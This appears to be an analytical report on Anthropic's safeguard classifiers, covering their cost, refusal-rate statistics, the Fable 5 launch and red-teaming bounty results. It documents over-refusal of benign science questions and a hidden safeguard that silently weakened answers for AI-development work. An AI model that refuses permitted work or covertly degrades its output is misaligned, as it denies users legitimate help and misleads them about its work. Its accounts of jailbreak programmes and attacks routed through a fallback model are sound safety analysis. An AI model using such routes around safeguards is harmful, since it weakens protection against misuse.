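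The choice of Opus 4 also makes the number smaller. In the month of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues report on, the system was guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, and every Opus 4 price was five times the Sonnet 4.5 price. If Anthropic derived the 1% from prices, the same traffic on Sonnet 4.5 would have an overhead of about 5%. There is a reasonable explanation for the choice, since the exchange classifier and the cascade both guarded Opus 4. But a 1% overhead on the most expensive model is a poor guide to the overhead on a cheaper one, because the same classifier costs more relative to the model it guards.

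### Costs outside the figures

These percentages cover only the compute used to run the classifiers. Training them costs extra, though perhaps not much. If each of the roughly 70,000 prompts in the post on re-use were as long as an average exchange on Claude.ai, one training pass would involve about 1.4 billion tokens. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much compute as reading it, so at Haiku 3.5's input price, that pass would cost about $3,300. Running the 2025 classifiers would cost that much after about 210,000 requests. Generating the data, running dozens of experiments and paying the researchers must cost far more than a single training run, and retraining after each new jailbreak repeats some of these costs.

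Red teaming is a separate expense. Sharma and colleagues paid participants $95,000 in the programme that tested the prototype system. At list prices, the later Haiku classifiers could run on about six million requests for that amount. Cunningham and colleagues offered maximum payouts of $25,000 to $35,000 in later programmes and eventually let participants use the guarded model without spending credits. These sums are small for a company with Anthropic's traffic, but a start-up with few users might spend more on testing its classifiers than on running them.

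Human review could easily cost as much as the compute, and may cost more when a classifier is as cheap to run as the production-grade system. Suppose a reviewer costs $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each flagged request, so each review costs $1. The production-grade system flags 0.05% of requests, so reviewing every flagged request would add 0.05 cents to the cost of the average request, or about 0.7% of the price of an average request to Sonnet.

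The overhead figures also exclude delay, although low delay was one of Sharma and colleagues' requirements. In the post on re-use, Cunningham and colleagues note that two-stage systems slow down only the conversations that reach the second stage. The production-grade system sends about one exchange in 18 to that stage.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) gives a fuller account of overhead, measuring tokens, running time, energy and API charges for several defences on a public set of conversations. Defences that made models write more tokens also took longer and used more energy. SmoothLLM and Llama Guard, two well-known defences, added the most overhead. A single price ratio would combine these measures into one number, even though a user waiting for an answer cares mainly about the time.

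The overhead figures also leave out the revenue lost when customers stop paying because the classifiers block their legitimate work. Losing 1% of revenue this way would cost Anthropic at least as much as a 1% compute overhead, so a classifier that uses less compute but wrongly blocks more people could cost more overall. Anthropic has treated false positives as a commercial problem, since it reworked Fable 5's biology safeguards within months to reduce them.

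## How refusal rates are measured

Anthropic has published refusal rates for its classifiers that range from about 44% of traffic down to 0.036%. Much of that range comes from better classifiers, and the rest comes from decisions about where to set the threshold, whose conversations to sample and what to count as a refusal.

### Three figures from 2025

Sharma and colleagues give a different kind of figure for each of their three systems:

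| System | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype system | About 44% | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved broad system | About 1.74% | False-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic |
| Chemical-weapons system | 0.38 percentage points | Refusals added to the guarded model's own, in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |

The prototype refused so much because the researchers prioritized robustness in its design and thresholds. Very few people on Claude.ai are trying to build weapons, so nearly all of the 44% must have been false positives. The improved broad system still blocked about one harmless request in 57, a rate the researchers called acceptable.

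The third figure is the increase over Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate without a classifier. The researchers drew the 5,000 conversations at random from users of the Free and Pro plans, so the sample left out companies that connect their own software to Claude.

An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations, and a count that small varies a good deal by chance. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 19 runs from about 11 to 30, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.23 and 0.59 points.

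In its February 2025 announcement, Anthropic describes the 0.38-point increase in refusals as "not statistically significant". The company seems to have compared the refusal rates with and without classifiers as if they came from two separate samples. On such a test, with samples of 5,000, an increase of this size is not significant if the model alone refuses more than about 0.8% of conversations. But the researchers apparently scored both systems on the same conversations, and a classifier can add refusals but cannot undo them. If so, the classifiers did cause the 19 extra refusals, and the only uncertainty is how common such refusals are across all traffic. A reader could easily take "not statistically significant" to mean that the classifiers had no effect.

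### Who gets blocked

An average over all traffic says little about the people whose work resembles what the classifier looks for. Sharma and colleagues also tested the chemical-weapons system on chemistry:

| Test | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% (beyond the model's own refusals) |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% (beyond the model's own refusals) |
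| Chemistry questions from GPQA | 26.05% |

MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. GPQA contains graduate-level questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Both are academic tests, so the researchers count every block as a mistake. The classifiers wrongly blocked questions about 17 times as often on GPQA as on MMLU. This matters to the company because it sells its models partly on their ability to answer expert questions.

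The WildChat test comes closest to what users really ask. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick out conversations about chemistry, kept those it was at least 99% confident about, and drew 1,000 of them. The guarded model refused 3.6% by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 34 conversations, raising the total to 7%. The researchers describe the conversations as benign, but under their printed instructions, a conversation qualified if somebody wanted chemistry information. The examples include buying chemicals, so some of those 34 blocks may have been correct.

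The rate for chemistry is 3.4%, about nine times the average of 0.38%. At the chemistry rate, someone who asks 20 unrelated questions a day has a 50% chance of at least one block each day, compared with 7% at the average rate.

#### Fewer mistakes from larger classifiers

The researchers then ran the MMLU and GPQA questions through classifiers of different sizes, and the larger ones generally blocked fewer questions. They conclude that the mistakes on hard questions happen mainly because small models are weak at chemistry, and that better models should make fewer.

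An operator can therefore avoid some refusals by using more compute. If the larger classifier checks everything, replacing Haiku classifiers with Sonnet ones raises the overhead in the 2025 design from 24% to 89% at list prices. A cascade, in which the larger classifier checks only escalated conversations, is much cheaper, and those conversations probably include most of the difficult chemistry.

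However, this evidence comes from an undemanding test. Robustness was fixed at 20% to make the comparison between sizes fair, which presumably means each classifier caught only a fifth of the attacks. A deployed classifier has to catch far more, and nobody has published the same comparison at a realistic threshold.

### Setting the threshold

A refusal rate is partly a decision. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that blocked the most attacks while staying within three limits:

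- On WildChat conversations with several turns, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate.
- On single WildChat prompts, the false-positive rate could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, the classifiers could add at most 5 percentage points.

OR-Bench is a large collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Ordinary traffic contains few such prompts, so a classifier could refuse nearly all of them and still have a low average refusal rate. The third limit guards against this.

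The search favours catching attacks, so it will tend to use up the false positives it is allowed. The production figure of 0.38 points is not far below the first limit of 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues calibrated both the last-generation system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the last-generation system refused 0.073%, almost twice the exchange classifier's 0.038%.

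The two rates most likely differ because the test collection and production traffic contain different mixtures of topics. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of chemistry conversations and 0.02% of all others. If 4% of the conversations in the test collection are about chemistry, the classifier flags about 0.1% of the collection overall. If only 1% of production conversations are about chemistry, it flags about 0.04% of them overall. Chemists don't benefit from the lower overall rate, because the classifier still flags 2% of their conversations.

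WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, a different product with different users. Some of those users surely asked for something dangerous, so the 0.1% also includes correct blocks. The mix of users can also change after calibration. If a new model attracts more biologists, the refusal rate will rise even though the classifier is the same.

### The 2026 production rates

The table compares the production-grade system with its predecessors. The daily totals are for a hypothetical service that handles 100 million requests a day, with every rate treated as a share of requests.

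| System | Published rate | Refusals per day | Production-grade rate, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-weapons system (2025) | 0.38% | 380,000 | 87% lower |
| Last-generation system | 0.073% | 73,000 | 32% lower |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 38,000 | 32% higher |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 0.036% | 36,000 | 39% higher |
| Production-grade system | 0.050% | 50,000 | |

Anthropic's summary of the 2026 paper reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate compared with "the original classifiers system", from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop came before the new designs. The last-generation system, which kept the 2025 design, had already reached 0.073%. That accounts for 0.307 of the 0.33 percentage points, or 93% of the improvement. Stricter calibration on WildChat and better training probably contributed.

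Anthropic had probably reached a refusal rate of about 0.04% some months before it measured 0.05% for the production-grade system. When it launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers, and by half since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May. A tenth of 0.38% is 0.038%, and half of 0.073% is about 0.037%, both very close to the rates of the exchange classifier and the cascade.

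The linear probe may explain the increase, since it flags more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers do. Or the traffic may have changed. The systems guarded different models, and Cunningham and colleagues say in a caption that the production rates come from the first week after deployment, while their main text gives a whole month for the production-grade system. Anthropic got a system that used an eighth of the cascade's compute and did better against attackers, which may well justify the increase of 0.014 percentage points.

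#### Problems with the 0.38% baseline

The 87% drop may understate the progress, because the 2026 systems covered all CBRN weapons, while the chemical-weapons system had a much narrower scope. Measured from the improved broad system's 1.74%, the drop is 97%.

The two papers may also use different units, which could make the progress look larger than it was. Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues report the share of queries refused. If a conversation contains eight queries and each has an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 0.4% of conversations will include a refusal, which is no better than the 2025 rate. The comparison is fair if Sharma and colleagues scored only one exchange per conversation, but they do not say whether they did.

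### What the 0.05% includes

Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05%, which they define as "the proportion of queries refused", so it includes harmful queries that were correctly blocked. Anthropic, however, calls the same figure a refusal rate "on harmless queries".

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and refuses 50,000 of them, or 0.05%. If 10,000 of the requests are real attempts to get help with weapons and the system blocks 9,000 of those, the other 41,000 refusals are mistakes, and the false-positive rate is 0.041%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what proportion of the real system's refusals are mistakes, so the 0.05% refusal rate is best treated as an approximate ceiling on the false-positive rate.

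The 0.05% refusal rate comes from what Cunningham and colleagues call a "shadow deployment", which ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Engineers normally use this term for running a new system on live traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. If the researchers mean the same thing, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries but did not refuse any. This is probably what happened, but they never say so outright. They write that the system "is used to guard" Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's summary describes "one month of deployment".

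The refusal rate in live use can differ from the rate in a shadow deployment because people react to being blocked. A chemist who gets a refusal may rephrase the question three times and trigger three more flags, or may stop asking questions. In a shadow deployment, the chemist gets an answer and has no reason to do either. Sonnet 4.5 also launched with earlier classifiers, whose blocks may have cut short some of the conversations that the new system was scoring. The rate in live use could therefore be higher or lower than 0.05%.

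Sampling error is a much smaller problem than it was in 2025. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 queries would contain only two or three flags, and measuring the rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 770,000 queries. A month of Anthropic's traffic should easily exceed that, though the researchers do not give the total.

### Outside tests on scientific questions

Cunningham and colleagues do not publish separate refusal rates for chemists or biologists, so their averages cannot show whether rates also improved for scientists. Outside researchers have tested newer Claude models on scientific questions and found much higher refusal rates. Most of these tests count refusals by a classifier together with refusals that come from the model's own training.

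*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 144 biology prompts that it classes as safe to answer, giving each model every prompt ten times. Most models answered more than 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, while Anthropic's other heavily safeguarded models answered between 86% and 89%.

These prompts are harder to judge than a biologist's usual questions. Marshall and colleagues deliberately took 10 of their 24 themes from areas close to the boundary, such as virology and bioweapons, and the two strictest models' refusals clustered in those themes. Those models were also among the best at refusing dangerous requests. Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts that the researchers think a model should refuse for general users.

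Refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. *SciHazard* (2026), another test of scientific safety, reports that Sonnet 4.6 rejected 74.8% of benign scientific queries, about three times its rate in *BioTIER*, but only 54.5% of harmful ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected 26.0% of the benign queries.

#### Comparing refusals of risky and harmless prompts

A refusal rate by itself cannot show whether a safeguard has good judgement, because a system that refuses everything will refuse every dangerous request. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, address this with 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same task but involve different proteins: a harmless human one, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from the most tightly controlled organisms or toxins. The researchers then calculate

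J = refusal rate on the riskiest prompts − refusal rate on the harmless prompts

J measures how closely refusals follow risk, so a system that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, though it ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts, so its additional refusals fell mainly on harmless work. Even the riskiest prompts describe legitimate research, however, so a high J does not show that a system's refusals are correct.

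Weidener and colleagues at Applied Scientific Intelligence also found signs that the Claude refusals came from a filter around the model. Of these refusals, 99.8% had the same reason code, which suggests a few standard messages rather than case-by-case reasoning. When the researchers varied the system prompt in a smaller test, the refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies changed by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. A separate classifier trained on a fixed list of topics would probably produce such steady rates, but the test cannot prove that one was responsible.

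The way researchers count refusals can affect results as much as the refusal rate itself. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to judge whether protein sequences were hazardous. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the benign sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%, respectively. Counting these refusals as detected hazards rather than excluding them changes the true-positive rate by about a factor of ten. Excluding them also removes most of the toxins from the test.

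#### False positives far from any weapon

Tests on chemistry and biology can miss classifier mistakes in other areas. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) used puzzles where a model must find the rule behind strings of ones and zeros. Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier refused 16% of them, although the strings contained no code or instructions. It refused 35 of the 120 puzzles with four examples, which left the rule ambiguous, but only 12 with eight examples. Fable 5's accuracy was 99% on the puzzles it answered and 89% with refusals counted as wrong answers, so comparing models by the second figure measures the classifier as well as the model.

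*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where the model refused standard medical exam questions and routine cases of inherited metabolic disease. The refusal rates per question were well above the average that Anthropic reports for Fable 5, which is under 5% of sessions. The gap is more striking because a session can contain many questions and a single refusal is enough to affect it, so a rate per question should be lower than a rate per session. The study could not determine whether the biology classifier was responsible.

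## What Claude Fable 5 showed about the cost of false positives

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted far more frequent interruptions than its research papers had reported. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of queries, while Fable 5's classifiers triggered in up to 5% of sessions. Anthropic could accept this partly because most people who triggered a classifier still got an answer from an older model.

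### The launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, went only to a small group of organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic explains in its launch post that when a classifier flags a Fable 5 request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. The distillation classifiers are meant to catch outsiders who train their own models on Claude's answers.

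Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, because it was worried about well-funded attackers and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although nobody had trained it for the task. Gene therapies use this virus to deliver treatment, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier models (*System Card*, 2026).

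The broad classifiers also let Anthropic offer general access weeks or months sooner than if it had waited for more precise ones, according to its August post on biology safeguards. Biologists therefore faced false positives so that everyone else could have the model earlier. The safeguards also took staff time, which the compute overhead figures don't include. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams.

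### Why a fallback costs less than a refusal

A user whose request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer if the system falls back to a slightly weaker model instead of refusing. For a question about a blood test, that answer may be just as useful. Suppose an answer from Fable is worth 100 points to a user, an answer from Opus 80 and a refusal nothing. The user then loses 100 points from a mistaken refusal and 20 from a mistaken fallback, so Anthropic could make five times as many mistaken fallbacks as mistaken refusals for the same total loss. This would let it lower its thresholds and catch more attacks.

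Falling back to an older model gives attackers an answer too, so the method is safe only if that model can't do much harm. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic also kept its older classifiers, which block requests about chemical and biological weapons outright. Even so, the fallback model may be the weaker part of the system. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), by the software blogger paddo, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, ran on the fallback model.

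The fallback is automatic on Claude's website and in its apps, but Anthropic blocks flagged requests by default when developers connect their own software to Claude. The developer receives a reason for the refusal and can either turn on automatic fallback or write code to retry with another model. Until the developer does one of these, users still get a refusal after a false positive, as they did with earlier classifiers.

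Fallbacks do the most damage on very hard tasks, which are the main reason to pay for Fable. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Both use the same underlying model, so the gap of 5.1 percentage points must come from the safeguards or from chance. paddo reports that Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

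If chance played no part, the safeguards must have intervened in at least 5.1% of the tasks. The true share was probably higher, because the fallback model would have completed some of those tasks. If Mythos would have completed 60% of the tasks where the safeguards intervened and the fallback model completed 30%, the safeguards intervened in about 17% of all tasks (5.1 divided by 0.30, the difference between the two completion rates). On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

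### Sessions and requests

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, since one flag is enough to count a whole session. If p is the chance that a classifier flags a single request, and flags are independent, the share of sessions with at least one flag is

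1 − (1 − p)^n

where n is the number of requests in a session. The same 5% of sessions can therefore correspond to very different rates per request:

| Requests per session | Share of requests flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 50 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.05% |

At 100 requests per session, which a long coding job could easily reach, the rate per request would match the paper's. But flags are not really independent, because they depend on the subject. If one session in 20 is about biology and the classifiers flag half the requests in those sessions, they flag 2.5% of all requests, regardless of session length. Under the launch rules, a working biologist would probably have had a fallback in nearly every session and a tax lawyer in almost none.

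Text that the user didn't write can also trigger a fallback. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the safeguards on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after Fable 5. The safeguards have the same two stages as the production-grade system and check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A programmer could therefore lose access to the stronger model because of a comment in someone else's code.

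### A suspension and a stricter classifier

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and since Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that this classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

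On Anthropic's own evidence, the extra false positives provided little direct protection. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit code as Fable 5, including Opus 4.8, which answers the flagged requests, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic generally justifies blocking harmless requests by arguing that many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier, so a wide safety margin keeps them away from the most dangerous abilities. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that widening the margin was worthwhile in this case.

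The new classifier also helped Anthropic get Fable 5 back on sale. The government lifted the controls after the company worked with it on the safeguard. A jailbreak that gave attackers almost nothing had kept the model unavailable for more than two weeks, which must have hurt Anthropic far more than a few extra fallbacks would. After that, the company had a strong incentive to block anything that might look bad in a report, even if it was not very dangerous.

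Some users complained in July that the model had become worse at coding and would not answer basic biology questions. According to paddo, outside testers took a day to find that the model had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Customers who judge a model by its results may not care about the distinction.

### The hidden limits on AI development

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that gave users no notice. It made Claude less effective at helping people build frontier language models, for example by designing specialised chips or the systems that spread training over many computers. jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the original system card, lists three methods:

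- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of weights

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits affected roughly 30% or more of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, which is plausible for AI developers, the share was at least about 3%.

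Anthropic says it was worried about speeding up AI development, and particularly about helping other developers build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards, but it is still uncertain how severe these risks are. Its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and it argues that enforcing this rule with classifiers avoids helping the companies most willing to break it.

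A hidden safeguard is harder to defeat, as with the silent flags in self-assessment. Someone who gets a slightly worse answer may not realise that a safeguard caused it. A visible safeguard therefore has to cover a wider range of requests to be equally robust, which means more false positives.

However, a hidden false positive is worse for the person it affects. A safety researcher who trains language models to study them might ask for help with a training system and get deliberately weakened code. The researcher couldn't tell whether the model, the safeguard or the original idea was at fault, and might abandon a good experiment. Anthropic would also lose one of its main ways of finding and fixing false positives, because nobody could report the mistake.

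Critics found the passage within a day. Willison (2026) quoted it on 10 June in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* and credited Jonathon Ready with pointing it out. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the visible fallbacks potentially frustrating but intellectually consistent, and says the hidden limits were the damaging part of the launch. mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* gives the harshest description, of a model that will "silently sabotage its own performance" when a request might compete with Anthropic.

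On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the system card to record that it had replaced the hidden limits with an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. It kept the restriction, but users of Claude's apps now get a notice, and developers get a stated reason for the refusal.

### Fewer fallbacks in August and September

On 7 August, Anthropic announced the rewritten biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. It mainly helped people trying to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology, and healthcare professionals who needed help with clinical tasks. Anthropic still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, by then Opus 5, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

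These subjects are hard to divide into harmless and harmful parts. Scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked all work on isolating toxins would have blocked this research, but one that allowed such work could help a poisoner.

In August, Anthropic applied the 85% reduction to biology-related fallbacks in general, but in September it wrote that the safeguards triggered 85% less often for *benign* requests about *elementary* biology and medicine. Suppose there were 1,000 biology fallbacks, 800 on harmless elementary questions and 200 on research. Under the August description, 150 would remain. Under the September description, the 800 would fall to 120 but the 200 may stay, leaving 320, a reduction of 68%. Researchers might see no improvement in either case.

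Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. It can look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 could not, but it still passes several tasks to Opus models. These include writing exploits, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic puts this improvement at 60%, but again uses the figure to mean two things. One passage describes 60% fewer false positives, and another describes around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The second figure includes correct interventions as well as mistakes, and some of the drop comes from permitting a task that the company used to block. It also doesn't show how many users notice a difference. If five sessions have four interventions each, cutting the total from 20 to 8 is a 60% reduction, but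 all five sessions may still have at least one.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that the release could set a new pattern for AI companies, in which they must address customers' concerns as well as offer a more intelligent model. Anthropic presented the safeguard changes, a price cut and new privacy options as responses to feedback.

Anthropic kept this division in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another pair of models with the same weights. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos 5.2 is for approved organisations. A biologist without approval may do better to choose an Opus model from the start. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 has no fallback for biology or chemistry because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those subjects.

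### Access for approved organisations

A classifier can't determine from a question about growing a virus whether the person asking works in a vaccine laboratory. So Anthropic checks who users are and gives approved ones a version with fewer restrictions. In September, it described two routes to Mythos: the Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work, and the Life Sciences Verification Program for professional research and development. A biologist in the second programme gets safeguards designed for research, but the other restrictions stay in place.

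Approval greatly reduces false positives, but only for the organisations that get it. At the time of the September release, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. A university group in Kenya or a self-employed security tester would have had the same fallbacks as before. By November, Anthropic had expanded both programmes.

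The checks also move some of the risk to account theft. Someone who steals an approved user's password gets the less restricted model, so Anthropic needs to monitor approved accounts as well.

### Keeping data to catch misuse

Along with the classifiers, Anthropic introduced a requirement to keep all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic, including that of businesses, for 30 days. It said it wouldn't train models on this data, and that its purposes included identifying and reducing false positives and detecting attacks spread over many requests. A hacker can divide a job into steps that look harmless separately, so software that checks each exchange and immediately deletes it may not detect the pattern.

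Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult to accept. A bank or law firm may have rules about who can read its records and may have to tell clients about every company that stores them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic changed its policy after customers raised such concerns. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September and began a public beta in November.

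Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the system, in which the customer keeps the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop weapons or the use of stolen passwords, and sends any flags to the customer's own staff for review. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable without data retention.

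The arrangement shifts part of the cost of false positives to the customer, who pays for storage and for the time staff spend checking flags, though Anthropic doesn't charge for the arrangement itself. It probably works well against an outsider with a stolen password, because the customer wants to catch that person too, but less well if the people reviewing the flags are involved in the misuse. It doesn't change the model's behaviour, so these customers get the same fallbacks as everyone else.

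Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that this was a self-selected group of large buyers, not a survey of the market. Within three months of the retention rule, large customers who shared a complaint had a temporary exemption and the promise of a new product. Professional biologists had waited just as long, but Anthropic was still offering them a programme that few could join.

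### Caution or self-protection

Fable 5's restrictions can be read as prudence about a dangerous model or as a company protecting its business. The answer differs between the four kinds of classifier:

| Subject | Harm that Anthropic wants to prevent | Programme for approved users |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Attacks on software and networks | Cyber Verification Program |
| Biology and chemistry | Development of weapons | Life Sciences Verification Program |
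| Distillation | Copies of Claude's abilities without its safeguards | Neither programme covers it |
| Building frontier models | Faster AI development by less careful companies | Neither programme covers it |

The first two are misuse classifiers in the sense of the research papers. Caution explains most of what they block, since Anthropic loses paying customers when it turns away biologists and security professionals, and gains no obvious advantage over rivals. Commercial interest better explains the timing of the release. A company concerned only with safety could have held the model back until the classifiers were precise, but Anthropic released it early with crude ones. The early release also benefited the many users who never ask about viruses or exploits.

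The other two protect Anthropic against competitors, whatever else they do. mkotlikov argues that the company trained its models on the open internet and then treated anyone who trained on its outputs as a thief. In a section heading of its system card, Anthropic calls the limits on building frontier models "competitive use safeguards", which fits this reading. Anthropic's safety argument is still coherent, because if powerful AI is dangerous, a rival that copies Claude and releases the result without safeguards undoes much of what the misuse classifiers achieve.

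That argument assumes the rival is less careful than Anthropic, but the classifiers detect only the activity, so a more careful developer would trigger them too. A weapons classifier doesn't depend on a similar assumption, because a nerve agent recipe is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. The safety case for restricting competitors is therefore weaker than the case for restricting weapons information, and Anthropic, which makes it, gains if the restriction works.

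Measures against copying a model (distillation) also inconvenience legitimate customers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped letting new developer accounts edit Claude's earlier replies while keeping the record of its reasoning, because people had used this to extract the reasoning for training. It plans to apply the change to all users with future models, and expects it to affect a small number of customers' software. The launch figure for fallbacks, under 5% of sessions, covers distillation as well as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, so some of those fallbacks were for preventing copying rather than attacks or weapons.

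## What the red-teaming figures show

The added compute and refusals are justified only if the classifiers stop determined attackers. Anthropic has tested this mainly by paying people to attack its systems, and has published how many succeeded.

### The first bounty programme

Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak against an unreleased system. Claude 3 Opus scored applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype. They estimate that 183 were active, meaning each sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of them.

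The researchers estimated the hours from usage logs. They divided time into equal blocks, counted the blocks in which a participant sent at least one query, and chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually quotes "over 3,000 hours", which is near the bottom of the range. Quoting a low figure is sensible because people may overstate their own hours.

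Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and submitted 113 reports. The researchers set aside 28, mostly because they were not applicable or attacked the wrong subject, and analysed the other 85. Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering the survey.

### How rubric grading works

Deciding whether an answer is detailed enough to be dangerous is hard, and Anthropic uses language models to do it:

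1. A helpful-only model answers the forbidden question five times, with no classifier in the way.
2. A language model lists the key points of each answer by topic, then merges the lists into one rubric.
3. The researchers calculate how many of the rubric's topics an average helpful-only answer covers, which is usually about two-thirds.
4. A language model puts the participant's answer into plain English if necessary and counts the topics it covers.

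Suppose a rubric has 12 topics and the average helpful-only answer covers eight. An answer that covers four meets the half-detail standard, which was enough to earn money in the bounty. An answer that covers eight meets the full-detail standard.

The automated tests of the chemical-weapons system had a lower pass mark than the bounty. An answer had to earn at least a quarter of the helpful-only score and cover at least two topics. In this example, two topics would be enough. But a language model also had to confirm that the answer addressed the original question, which the bounty did not require.

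An answer can score well on a rubric by covering the right topics even if its instructions don't work. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much the guarded model's abilities suffered under two attacks of a kind that had beaten the previous generation of classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly. It answered 32.3% correctly under one attack, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and 49% under the other. An attacker can therefore get past the classifiers and still receive poor advice. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that other attacks could impair the model less.

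### What the participants achieved

Apart from one report that depended on an implementation error, no report answered all ten questions at half detail. Nine reports answered more than six. At full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six by combining several reports.

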